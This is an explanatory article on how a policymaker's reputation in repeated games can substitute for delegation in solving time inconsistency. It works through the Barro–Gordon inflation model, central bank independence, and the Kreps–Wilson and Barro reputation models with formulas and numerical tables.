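# Reputation in repeated games as an alternative to delegation for solving time inconsistency

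## Why a policymaker's promise may not be believed

Time inconsistency is a common problem in which a plan is best for its maker when announced, but no longer best once other people have acted on it. The standard example is a government or central bank that promises low inflation. Workers and firms who believe the promise sign wage contracts that assume stable prices, and a burst of inflation would then make labour cheaper and raise employment. People who see this coming do not believe the promise, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. One remedy is to hand the decision to a body that politicians cannot easily influence, usually an independent central bank. Another relies on repetition, because a policymaker who needs the public's trust again every year may keep the promise to stay trusted.

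Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the problem its modern form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and illustrated it with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off with no houses on the plain, because the dams and levees to protect them would cost too much. The government announces that it will not build any. If everybody believed this, nobody would live there. But once the houses stand, protecting them is worth the money, and anyone thinking of building can work that out in advance. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government breaks its promise because the houses are now there, even though its values and information haven't changed.

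Taxes on savings create the same problem. In *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), its account of the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a government that can tax either capital or labour. Before people have saved, a moderate tax on capital is best, since a heavy one would discourage saving. After they have saved, the capital already exists, so taxing all of it away does no further damage and allows a lower tax on work. Savers foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise all its revenue from labour, and its citizens are worse off than under the moderate capital tax it could not credibly promise.

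This problem can arise even when the government's preferences don't change. People's expectations limit what the government can achieve, and by the time it acts, those expectations have already had their effect. The Academy distinguishes this from an older problem, studied by Robert Strotz in the 1950s, in which a person's preferences themselves change over time, as when someone resolves to start saving next month but would rather spend when the month comes.

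### The monetary case

Surprise inflation can benefit a government in two ways. First, it can reduce unemployment. Firms and workers set wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people, and unemployment drops below its natural rate, the level it tends towards when there are no surprises. Second, surprise inflation reduces the real value of government debt. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) pointed out that the United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation cut the real value of the debt by about $10 billion, more than the Federal Reserve raised by creating money that year.

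Barro and Gordon put the gains and the harm into one cost function:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πe)

Here z is the policymaker's loss for the period, so lower is better. The policymaker chooses the inflation rate, π, and πe is the rate people expected when they made their contracts. The positive number a measures how harmful inflation is. Because π is squared, a rise from 4 to 5 percent does more harm than a rise from 0 to 1. The positive number b is the value of each point of surprise inflation. It multiplies only the gap between actual and expected inflation, so fully expected inflation brings no benefit, and inflation below expectations adds to the loss.

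The first term is less well justified than the second. Barro and Gordon admitted that economists did not have a very convincing explanation of why steady inflation should be so costly, though the public plainly thinks it is. They also let b vary at random from year to year, since a war or an oil shock can make surprise inflation more attractive, but a fixed b is enough to show the problem.

### Three outcomes and a trap

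Under discretion, the policymaker chooses inflation afresh each period and takes people's expectations as given. Raising inflation slightly adds to the policymaker's loss at a rate of aπ and reduces it at a rate of b, so the policymaker raises inflation until aπ = b, which gives π = b/a. Expected inflation does not appear in this condition, so b/a is the best choice whatever people expect. People can work this out too, so they expect b/a. The surprise is then zero, so the second term is zero and only the harm from inflation remains, which is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/2a. This inflation of b/a, which brings no benefit, is called the inflation bias.

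Under commitment, a rule set in advance prevents the policymaker from changing policy later. People expect the inflation that the rule prescribes, so π equals πe and only the first term of the cost remains. The cost is then lowest at zero inflation, where it is 0.

Now suppose people expect the zero-inflation rule but nothing holds the policymaker to it. The policymaker's best choice is again inflation of b/a, but this time it is a complete surprise. The cost is b²/2a − b²/a = −b²/2a, which is lower than the zero cost of stable prices. Barro and Gordon called the gain from cheating on the rule, b²/2a, the temptation.

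The table shows these for a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent. The last row adds a case, derived from the same formula, in which people expect the discretionary rate but the policymaker keeps prices stable.

| Outcome | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost | Cost if a = 1, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on people who expect the rule | 0 | b/a | −b²/2a | −8 |
| Zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
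| Discretion | b/a | b/a | b²/2a | 8 |
| Stable prices that nobody expected | b/a | 0 | b²/a | 16 |

Cheating is the best outcome on the list for the policymaker, but a public that understands the policymaker's position will never let it happen. The rule is second best, but without enforcement the policymaker would abandon it to cheat, so the result is discretion. An honest policymaker cannot escape this by keeping prices stable, because doing so when the public is sceptical causes twice the loss of giving in. Wages have already risen in expectation of 4 percent inflation, and if the inflation does not come, labour becomes too expensive and firms lay people off.

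A policymaker's promise may not be believed because nothing makes a future policymaker care about what people expected beforehand. This problem arises even when the policymaker wants what citizens want. Barro and Gordon meant z to stand for the preferences of a typical citizen. Citizens gain from surprise inflation because income taxes and unemployment benefits already leave people working less than would be good for everyone, and the surprise offsets part of that. In Barro (1986), *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, everybody again shares the policymaker's objective, so there is no conflict between a public and its agent. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's result was that it holds even in a society of identical households. The problem also arises without short-sightedness,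 since Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the effects of each decision on the entire future.

A policymaker who cares more about the unemployed has a higher b, which raises inflation and leaves unemployment unchanged.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that people forecast well. When Kydland and Prescott wrote, economists usually modeled expected inflation as a mechanical function of past inflation, and a public that forecasts this way can be fooled for a while. They replied that people notice who is in office and what that person wants, and that expectations shift at once when the administration changes. They conceded that the evidence on rational forecasts was still open to debate. But their case against choosing whatever policy looks best at each date requires only that the public can partly predict what the policymaker will do.

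### Rules, delegation and reputation

The most direct remedy is a binding rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested legislation that takes effect only after a delay, so that nobody can use it to surprise people. The Academy objects that such rules have to be simple, so they cannot respond to events their drafters did not foresee. A fixed inflation rate or exchange rate might let output swing so widely that discretion would have been better.

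Delegation is meant to keep some of that flexibility. The government gives the decision to a body insulated from the people who would be tempted. Insulation alone would not change the result above, because an independent official with the same a and b would also choose b/a. The official also needs a different aim, which can come from a legal mandate or from temperament, as in Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Insulation then stops the government from overruling that official when a surprise looks attractive.

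In practice, insulation consists of legal provisions, and Romelli (2024), in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, scores the central bank laws of 155 countries on 42 of them. A governor should serve longer than the electoral cycle and have limited prospects of reappointment, which gives the governor less reason to please the politicians who decide on it. A term of more than eight years earns full marks, while a four-year term earns a quarter of them. The law should allow dismissal only for reasons unconnected with policy, such as incapacity or breaking the law, and a bank scores zero on that item if the executive can remove its governor at will. Price stability should be the sole or primary objective, and the bank should have final authority on matters the law names as its goals. It should lend to the government little or not at all, and set its own budget. Romelli's companion paper,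 *Trends in central bank independence* (2024), uses these measures and finds that legal independence has continued to rise in both rich and poor countries around the world.

These scores measure what statutes say, and a government can test whether a statute binds it. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. The Supreme Court upheld the protection by five votes to four on 29 June 2026 and required notice and a hearing before any removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court struck down similar protection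 at the Federal Trade Commission, on reasoning that applies to most other independent agencies.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's position would have reduced Fed governors' protection from removal to "little more than at-will employment", according to Sherman (2026) in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*. A footnote left the president free to try again to remove Cook with proper procedure. No president has ever fired a Fed governor. In October the White House set up a committee to recommend whether there is cause, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*. By mid-November Cook had declined to appear before it, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Insulating a central bank therefore also relies on a promise by the government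 to leave the bank alone, and the value of that promise depends on what happens when the government would rather interfere.

Barro and Gordon proposed that a reputation formed through repeated dealings with the public might substitute for a formal, binding rule, because a policymaker who cheats this year has to face the same people next year.

### Repeated play and two meanings of reputation

In a repeated game, as Rasmusen (2005) puts it in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, the players make the same decision repeatedly in the same environment, and only the history of play changes. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available given everyone else's. In the one-period monetary problem, discretion is an equilibrium. The zero-inflation rule is not when nothing binds the policymaker, who would do better to depart from it.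 Cheating is not an equilibrium either, because people would not go on expecting zero inflation. With repetition, the policymaker must also consider next year's losses, weighted by the discount factor q. This equals 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 5 percent, a loss of 100 next year counts as about 95 today. A patient policymaker has a q near 1. One who expects to be gone by next year may have a q close to 0, which brings back the one-period problem.

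The word "reputation" covers two different mechanisms here. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, start from the observation that people distrust a watch from a stranger on a subway platform and trust one from an established jeweller. One explanation is that customers would stay away after a fraud, so the jeweller does better by staying honest. In this sense a reputation is a threat of lost trust. Everyone already knows what the jeweller wants, so customers learn nothing about the jeweller from a long record of honest dealing. The record matters only because they have made their trust depend on it, and the same game has other equilibria in which they do not.

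The other explanation is that customers are unsure whether a jeweller is honest. Some jewellers may be honest however profitable fraud is, and each fair sale makes it more likely that a particular jeweller is one of them. Reputation in this sense is a belief about a hidden type, and even a jeweller with no scruples has a reason to imitate an honest one for a while. Barro (1986) measures a policymaker's reputation as the probability the public assigns to the policymaker being committed to low inflation.

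The two mechanisms differ in what happens after a broken promise. If reputation works as a threat, breaking the promise triggers a punishment, which can end after a fixed time with trust fully restored. If reputation is instead the public's belief about the policymaker's type, and the committed type never inflates, the public learns from a single burst of inflation that this policymaker is not committed, and later good behaviour cannot change that conclusion.

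## Reputation as the fear of losing trust: the Barro–Gordon model

In their 1983 model, Barro and Gordon treat reputation as trust that the public can withdraw. If surprise inflation this year makes people expect more inflation next year, the policymaker is worse off later, and that loss may outweigh the initial gain.

### How people form their expectations

The game has no final year. At the start, the policymaker announces an inflation rate, π, which may be zero or higher. Each year after that, people expect the announced rate if last year's inflation matched what they had expected, and the discretionary rate, b/a, if it did not. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy because a single breach sets off the loss of trust.

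Suppose the discretionary rate, b/a, is 10 percent and the policymaker has promised 2 percent. For some years people expect 2 percent and get it. Then the policymaker cheats and sets inflation at 10 percent. The next year people expect 10 percent and set wages to match. The policymaker delivers 10 percent, since b/a is the best choice whatever people expect. Because inflation has matched expectations again, people go back to expecting 2 percent the year after, so cheating has brought the policymaker one good year and one bad one.

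People in this model react to any mismatch between actual and expected inflation, so a policymaker who tried to win back trust by delivering 2 percent during the bad year would cause a recession and still fail. To regain trust, the policymaker has to deliver the 10 percent inflation that people expect. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, points out that the policymaker has no reason to do otherwise, since 10 percent gives both the lowest loss that year and the lowest expected inflation for the next.

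A policymaker also loses as much trust by overshooting by a tenth of a point as by eight points, so one who cheats at all raises inflation all the way to b/a. Rogoff thought this sudden jump in expectations was perhaps the least plausible feature of the model.

### Temptation and enforcement

Suppose people trust the promise and expect π. Keeping it costs the policymaker (a/2)π², because there is no surprise. Breaking it means choosing b/a, which costs (a/2)(b/a)² − b(b/a − π). The temptation for any promised rate is the difference between the two:

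temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

The temptation grows with the gap between the promised inflation rate and the discretionary one. It is largest when the policymaker promises zero inflation, and it disappears when the promised rate is π = b/a, because discretion would produce that rate anyway.

The cost of cheating arrives a year later. Inflation is then b/a when it could have been π, and people expect it in either case, so the policymaker bears (a/2)(b/a)² where keeping the promise would have cost (a/2)π². Barro and Gordon call the discounted difference the enforcement:

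enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

The policymaker keeps the promise if enforcement is at least as large as temptation, and would cheat otherwise. People can do this calculation too, so they would not believe a promise that the policymaker would break. As a result, neither cheating nor punishment happens in equilibrium.

A promise of zero inflation always fails this test. The temptation is (a/2)(b/a)², and the enforcement is q times that amount, which is smaller for any q below 1. The gain from the surprise is the same size as the loss from lower trust, but the loss is discounted because it comes a year later. With a = 1 and b = 10, breaking the promise gains 50, and at q = 0.9 the discounted loss is only 45.

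The gain and the loss are equal only because of the particular cost function, as Barro and Gordon acknowledged. Armenter (2016), in *Sustainable Monetary Policy and Inflation Expectations*, uses a version in which the policymaker wants output to reach a target above its normal level, and the loss rises with the square of the shortfall. Extra output is then worth less as output nears the target, so surprise inflation brings a smaller gain. One year of punishment is enough to enforce the ideal inflation rate in this version if q is at least 1/(1 + κ²), where κ is the extra output from one point of surprise inflation. For κ = 1, a q of 0.5 is enough. The conflict between temptation and enforcement is therefore more general than the result that the ideal promise fails.

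### The lowest inflation rate that people can believe

A policymaker who can't credibly promise zero inflation can still credibly promise a rate below 10 percent. The table compares temptation and enforcement for several promised rates, again with a = 1 and b = 10.

| Promised inflation (percent) | Temptation | Enforcement, q = 0.9 | Enforcement, q = 0.5 | Enforcement, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
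| 0 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 24.8 | 9.9 |
| 3.33 | 22.2 | 40 | 22.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 6.67 | 5.6 | 25 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the promised inflation rate rises slightly above zero, the policymaker's gain from cheating (the temptation) falls sharply, while the loss from cheating (the enforcement) hardly changes.

The exact crossing point follows from the two formulas. Since (b/a)² − π² equals (b/a − π)(b/a + π), both sides contain the factor b/a − π. Dividing it out leaves the condition b/a − π ≤ q(b/a + π), or

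π ≥ (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

Every rate from this minimum up to b/a is credible. Barro and Gordon focus on the minimum, the best enforceable rule, by assuming that people accept whatever credible rate the policymaker announces. However, the model does not rule out the other credible rates.

With a discretionary rate of 10 percent, the lowest credible rate is 0.53 percent at q = 0.9, 3.33 percent at q = 0.5 and 6.67 percent at q = 0.2. The harm rises with the square of inflation, so at q = 0.5, where inflation is a third of the discretionary rate, the harm is a ninth of what it would be under discretion. At q = 0.9, reputation removes more than 99 percent of the harm.

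A q of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of 100 percent per period, which seems implausibly high if a period is a year. At an ordinary discount rate of 5 percent a year, the lowest credible inflation rate would be 0.24 percent. A period in this model is the time during which the policymaker can benefit from a surprise before people adjust, so slow adjustment weakens reputation. If wage contracts ran for three years and a loss of trust lasted for the next three, the lowest credible inflation rate would rise to about 0.7 percent at the same annual discount rate.

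Because the lowest credible rate is proportional to b/a, anything that makes surprise inflation more valuable still raises inflation under reputation, though by less than under discretion. If a rise in public debt pushed the discretionary rate from 10 to 15 percent, the lowest credible rate for a policymaker with q = 0.9 would rise from 0.53 to 0.79 percent. According to Barro and Gordon, wars raise this rate in two ways, because governments need revenue, which raises b, and care less about the future, which lowers q.

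Barro and Gordon also hoped the model would explain actual inflation, including why American inflation and unemployment had both risen over the previous ten to fifteen years. Taylor, in *Comments on the Barro and Gordon paper*, objected that reputation makes this harder to explain, because inflation should be closer to zero when policymakers have a stronger fear of losing trust. The numbers above support his objection, since only a policymaker who cared very little about the following year would choose inflation near 7 percent.

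Taylor also had a broader doubt. A government could abolish existing patents every year so that everyone could use the inventions, but inventors would then stop inventing. Governments don't do this, and Taylor found it hard to see why people wouldn't also adopt low inflation if they could see the case for it just as clearly. *Rules versus Discretion* (Barro 1984) offers a partial answer. Formal law protects patents, and laws are hard to change. Money has had less reliable protection. In 1933, the Gold Standard Act failed to protect Americans who held gold or had written contracts in it. Taylor's example shows that societies can solve time inconsistency, but not that reputation alone is enough.

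### Longer punishments

One year of lost trust is an arbitrary length. If people withdraw their trust for n years after a breach, the policymaker bears the extra cost of discretion in each of them, and the enforcement becomes

(q + q² + … + qⁿ)(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

Zero inflation is now credible whenever q + q² + … + qⁿ is at least 1. This requires a q of at least about 0.62 for two years of punishment and about 0.54 for three. If people never trust the policymaker again, the sum is q/(1 − q), which reaches 1 when q is 0.5. The table shows the lowest credible inflation rate when discretion would give 10 percent.

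| Discount factor q | One year of punishment | Two years | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 6.67 | 6.13 | 6.00 |

The second year of punishment makes a large difference to a moderately patient policymaker. But even permanent punishment has little effect on a very impatient one, because nearly all of it falls in years to which the policymaker gives little weight. At q = 0.2, extending the punishment from one year to forever lowers inflation by only two thirds of a point.

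Under Armenter's loss function, endless punishment enforces the ideal rate if q is at least 1/(2 + κ²). This threshold is always below 0.5 and approaches 0.5 when surprise inflation has little effect on output. Under either loss function, a policymaker who weights next period at least half as much as this one can keep the ideal promise if breaking it would permanently destroy trust.

The model doesn't determine how long people stay distrustful. The period can't be zero, because a policymaker who could restore trust at once would lose nothing by cheating. A longer punishment always looks better, because nobody cheats in equilibrium and so the punishment is never carried out. Barro and Gordon likened an endless punishment to the death penalty. They expected a shorter one to be best if the public could mistake bad luck for cheating, since people would then sometimes punish a policymaker who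 had done nothing wrong.

*Monetary Policy and Reputational Equilibria*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, tries to derive the length of punishment from within the model. It adds a "chisel-proof" condition, under which the public never gains by tolerating a small breach. This condition determines how long the public withholds its trust and yields a single low inflation rate.

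A direct penalty could also make up for a weak threat. In *Equilibrium Under Inflation Targeting in an Infinitely Repeated Game* (Cunha, 2023), the central bank bears a fixed penalty whenever inflation differs from its announced target, on top of the public's loss of trust. In the example with a = 1, b = 10 and q = 0.9, a central bank that breaks a zero-inflation promise gains 50 and loses 45 through lost trust, so an immediate penalty of 5 would offset the difference.

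### Why people carry out the punishment

In this model, nobody has to organise the "punishment" of a central bank that has misled the public. A boycott by millions of workers and firms would be hard to organise, and people would have good reason to abandon it, since a year of high inflation hurts them too.

Each person only wants to forecast inflation correctly, which Rogoff represents with a loss equal to the square of the person's own forecasting error. One worker or firm is too small to affect the inflation rate. After a breach, a worker who sees that everybody else expects 10 percent knows that the policymaker will deliver 10 percent, and so expects 10 percent as well.

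Someone who forgave the policymaker early and signed a contract based on 2 percent inflation would lose about 8 percent of their real wage. Someone who still expected 10 percent after everyone else had gone back to 2 would ask for too high a wage and might lose the job. People who depart from the common expectation hurt only themselves, so carrying out the threat is in each person's own interest, which makes the threat believable.

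This is true even though people gain when a surprise leads others to work more, because nobody gains from getting their own forecast wrong. Stokey similarly notes that the private sector is not a "team", since households have the same kind of interests but each looks after its own. Separate households therefore have no way to agree to overlook the breach and spare themselves a year of high inflation, as a team might.

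The argument would change if one trade union bargained over wages for the whole country, because it could consider how the central bank would respond when choosing its wage demands. In his 1986 paper, Barro doubted that this case fits the model, because a private sector that could act as one might already have dealt with the shortfall in employment that makes surprise inflation worthwhile.

Each person's forecast is correct partly because everyone else makes the same one, so other sets of expectations could also be self-fulfilling. Barro wrote in 1984 of the "bootstrap character" of these equilibria.

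The same reasoning applies to taxes on savings. Kehoe and Chari (1989), in *Sustainable Plans*, consider economies with many competing households, in which both government policy and private decisions can depend on the whole history of past policy. They require each decision to be sensible for whoever makes it after any history, including one in which the government has broken its word. They then work out every outcome that can last under these conditions in a model of capital taxation. Savers who stop saving after a heavy capital tax do so because they expect another, not to punish the government.

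### Promises that allow for emergencies

Promising a fixed inflation rate works poorly when b, the value of surprise inflation, varies a lot from year to year. Barro and Gordon suppose that the policymaker sees b before choosing inflation, while people have to form their expectations earlier. This can happen even if the policymaker has no secret information, as long as people sign contracts or buy government bonds before they learn that year's b.

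Suppose a = 1, and b is 8 in calm years and 18 in emergencies, which come one year in five. Under discretion, inflation is 8 percent in calm years and 18 percent in emergencies, and people expect the average, 10 percent. Inflation is therefore 8 points higher than expected in emergencies and 2 points lower than expected in calm years.

The ideal rule keeps those surprises and removes the 10 percent average. Inflation in each year is (b − b̄)/a, where b̄ is the average value of b. In the example, prices fall by 2 percent in calm years and rise by 8 percent in emergencies, and people expect zero inflation. The table compares the average yearly cost of several policies, with gains shown as negative numbers.

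| Policy | Calm years | Emergencies | Expected inflation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 8 | 18 | 10 | 42 |
| Zero inflation every year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero in calm years, 8 in emergencies | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | −6.4 |
| Ideal rule | −2 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Best enforceable rule, q = 0.9 | −1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | −7.9 |

Under the ideal rule, the policymaker causes falling prices and a mild recession in calm years, even though stable prices would be better for everyone in those years. Doing so lowers expected inflation, which makes the surprise in an emergency larger. If calm years brought zero inflation and emergencies brought 8 percent, people would expect 1.6 percent on average, and the surprise in an emergency would shrink from 8 points to 6.4. A point of surprise is worth 18 in an emergency and only 8 in a calm year, so the policymaker gives up surprise in calm years to get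 more of it in emergencies. Barro and Gordon describe this as biting the bullet in ordinary times to invest in credibility, which the policymaker can then use when it matters most.

Reputation can't quite enforce this rule either. In both calm years and emergencies, cheating means 10 points more inflation than the rule allows, so the temptation is always 50. The harm from losing trust is 50q, as it was for a fixed promise of zero. The best enforceable version adds a constant amount of inflation to every year, the same amount as before (0.53 percentage points at q = 0.9), and leaves the surprises the same size.

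The policymaker's patience, measured by the discount factor, may also vary from year to year. The ideal rule does not depend on it, because patience does not affect the current harm or benefit of inflation. An enforceable rule must allow more inflation in years when the policymaker is unusually impatient, because people would not believe a promise of low inflation then.

Barro saw something like a contingent rule in the history of the gold standard. Governments tended to leave gold during wars, which let them raise revenue through inflation, and he argued that this did not necessarily break the rules. He thought the later return to gold at the old price, which required costly disinflation, was probably an important part of the enforcement.

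Exceptions are hard to police, however, because people may struggle to tell a real emergency from ordinary cheating, and a policymaker who has cheated will want to call it an emergency. Barro therefore preferred simple rules, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars. Such rules give up some of the gains in the table, but people can check whether the policymaker has kept them.

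### A known last year

All of these results require that nobody knows when the game will end. Suppose everyone knows that the policymaker will leave after four years and doesn't care what happens afterward. In the fourth year, the policymaker has no future trust to lose, so enforcement is zero. The policymaker will choose 10 percent inflation, and people expect it.

People expect 10 percent inflation in the fourth year whatever happens in the third, so the policymaker can't gain their trust by keeping a promise of low inflation in the third year. The policymaker therefore chooses 10 percent in that year too. The same argument then applies to the second year and the first, so people expect high inflation from the start and get it. A longer term would make no difference, because the argument applies to a hundred years just as it does to four.

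Game theorists know this reasoning from Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978, which Rasmusen works through. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of twenty markets, one after another. A price war in an early market might deter later competitors. In the last market there are no later competitors to deter, so the store will share the market peacefully. The competitor in the nineteenth market knows this, and so knows that a price war there would achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first, so the store never starts a price war. The argument is logically sound, but few people would expect a real store to behave that way.

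Barro and Gordon avoid the problem by assuming that the game has no known end, although it may stop in any given year. The chance of stopping works like extra impatience. Suppose a policymaker with a discount factor q of 0.95 has a one-in-four chance of leaving after each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and with one year of punishment the lowest credible inflation rate is 1.7 percent. This policymaker stays for four years on average, but one who is certain to stay for exactly four years can't credibly promise inflation below 10 percent.

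Such a large difference between two similar situations is a reason for caution about the model. In his 1986 paper, Barro named two shortcomings of the model, its dependence on an endless horizon and the number of possible equilibria. Rogoff showed that the unravelling is fragile too. It can fail if the one-year game has more than one equilibrium, because people can then threaten to expect the worse one in the final year. It also fails if the policymaker cares even slightly about what happens after leaving.

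Barro and Gordon's formulas show that low inflation can be credible even when policymakers care little about what happens after they leave office. Suppose each policymaker serves four years, with a discount factor q of 0.95 between years of the term, and gives the first year after leaving only a twentieth of the weight of the last year in office. Suppose also that people would hold a breach in the last year against the successor. The lowest credible inflation rate in the last year is then about 7.8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent under discretion. That small difference gives the policymaker something to lose in the third year, so the rate can be 3.9 percent that year, 1.0 percent in the second, and 0.3 percent in the first.

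## Reputation as belief about the policymaker's type: Backus, Driffill and Barro

Backward induction from a known last year works only if everyone is certain what the policymaker, or the chain store, will do in that year. If people instead see a small chance that the policymaker is committed to low inflation, a year of stable prices gives them some evidence that the next year will be stable too. A policymaker who isn't committed then has a reason to keep prices stable to provide that evidence.

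### A small doubt in the chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a doubt of this kind to the chain-store game. In their example, a competitor who enters a market gains 1/2 if the store shares it peacefully, loses 1/2 in a price war, and gets nothing by staying out. An ordinary store gets nothing from sharing, loses 1 in a price war, and earns more than 1 when the competitor stays out. If there were only one market, it would never fight. But competitors think there is a one-in-ten chance that the store is tough, meaning it prefers a price war to sharing.

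If there are twenty markets, the first seventeen competitors stay out. Even an ordinary store would certainly fight any of the first sixteen, because sharing a market once would prove that it was ordinary and bring in every later competitor. There is some chance that the store would share the market with the seventeenth, but too small a chance to make entering worthwhile. The eighteenth enters. An ordinary store fights it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a price war is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4. If the store fights, competitors raise their estimate of the probability that it is tough from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

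A much smaller doubt has nearly the same effect. If competitors think there is a one in a thousand chance that the store is tough, they still stay out as long as more than ten markets remain. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the store can deter entry even when every competitor knows it is ordinary, provided they are unsure whether the others know.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion independently. In their model, competitors suspect that the established firm follows a fixed rule of always fighting. This suspicion could be reasonable, because the firm might be involved in a larger game in which fighting pays, it might have bound itself in advance, or it might be a group of managers whose joint decisions don't maximise any one thing. They also calculated how many challenges a firm that always fights could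 face. Suppose staying out is worth at least three quarters as much to a competitor as peaceful entry. If competitors put the probability that the firm always fights at one in a thousand, it faces at most four challenges, however many markets there are. The limit is nine for a probability of one in a million and fourteen for one in a billion.

### Why a doubted disinflation causes a recession

Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* (1984), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985, applied Kreps and Wilson's analysis to governments. An uncommitted government replaces the ordinary store, and a burst of inflation replaces sharing a market. Because a burst of inflation would show the public that the government is uncommitted, such a government may keep inflation low for a time, and it does better than it would under discretion with no reputation at stake.

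The same doubt explains why reducing inflation can be painful. Suppose inflation has been 10 percent and a new government promises zero. People think there is a 60 percent chance of getting zero this year and a 40 percent chance of getting 10, so they expect 4 percent and set wages accordingly. If the government keeps its promise, inflation is lower than those wages allowed for, which causes a recession, though a milder one than if nobody had believed the promise. In Backus and Driffill's model, this happens even if all prices are perfectly flexible, because people have to forecast what the government will do, and a sensible forecast gives some weight to a broken promise. Economists often blame such recessions on old contracts or slow price adjustment instead.

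In that model only the government's type is hidden. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, let the private sector have a hidden type as well. The government does not know whether wage-setters will give up their high demands, and wage-setters do not know whether the government will give up its tight policy. Both sides choose partly at random and learn from what the other does until one side's type is revealed. Wage-setters who hold to their high demands then add to the output lost during the disinflation.

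Kreps and Wilson had already analyzed a contest of this kind between a store and a single competitor, and likened it to the game of chicken. Each side loses something now if it holds out for another round, but loses something in every remaining round if it gives in. A weak player therefore gives in with a small probability in each round. For a disinflation, this would mean that a recession can drag on because each side hopes the other will give in first, even though both would do so eventually.

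The two-sided game fits only an economy where a single union bargains for everyone. Barro assumed many separate workers and firms, so in his model the policymaker is the only player with private information, and the public simply forecasts what the policymaker will do.

### Barro's model: how people learn

The policymaker takes office in period 0 and leaves after period T, and everybody knows T. Both types of policymaker share the citizens' cost function from the Barro–Gordon model and differ only in whether they can bind themselves. The committed type has made a binding promise of zero inflation in every period. The uncommitted type chooses inflation each period to minimize expected present and future costs.

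At the start, people assign probability α₀ to the policymaker being committed. This could be the share of committed people among potential appointees, though economists dispute where such a belief would come from.

The uncommitted type has two sensible choices in any period. It can choose zero inflation, which keeps its type hidden, or the discretionary rate of b/a, which brings the largest immediate gain but permanently reveals its type. Once its type is known, the backward argument from the last period applies in full, so inflation stays at b/a until the end and people expect it.

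Let αₜ be people's belief at the start of period t that the policymaker is committed, given that inflation has been zero so far. Let pₜ be the probability that an uncommitted policymaker keeps inflation at zero in that period. People will see inflation of b/a only if the policymaker is uncommitted and also stops imitating the committed type, so they expect

πeₜ = (b/a)(1 − αₜ)(1 − pₜ)

If inflation turns out to be zero, they update their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

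αₜ₊₁ = αₜ / [αₜ + (1 − αₜ)pₜ]

The denominator is the total probability of zero inflation across both types. The belief does not change if an uncommitted policymaker would certainly have chosen zero too (pₜ = 1), and it jumps to 1 if an uncommitted policymaker would certainly have inflated (pₜ = 0). Between these extremes, zero inflation raises the belief by more when pₜ is lower.

### When to stop imitating

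An uncommitted policymaker who has behaved well so far can cheat now or wait one more period and cheat then. As in the earlier model, cheating now brings an immediate gain of b²/2a, the temptation. The cost is that people will expect full discretion next period, which means a loss of b²/2a. A policymaker who waits can spring a surprise next period, at a cost of only −b²/2a + bπeₜ₊₁. From the period after that, the two paths are the same. The enforcement is the discounted difference:

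enforcement = q(b²/a − bπeₜ₊₁)

Setting this equal to the temptation, with q = 1/(1 + r), gives the expected inflation at which the policymaker is indifferent between cheating now and cheating a period later:

πeₜ₊₁ = (b/a)(1 − r)/2

The policymaker does better to wait before cheating if people will expect less inflation next period than they do now, because a surprise will be worth more then, and to cheat at once if they will expect more.

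Indifference matters because, late in the game, people can't be certain what an uncommitted policymaker will choose. Suppose a = 1, b = 10 and r = 0.10, so the discretionary rate is 10 percent and the temptation is 50. In the next-to-last period, people think there is a 0.10 probability that the policymaker is committed. If they were sure that an uncommitted policymaker would choose zero inflation, they would learn nothing from seeing it and would expect 9 percent in the last period. Waiting would be worth about 9, less than the temptation of 50, so an uncommitted policymaker would cheat immediately.

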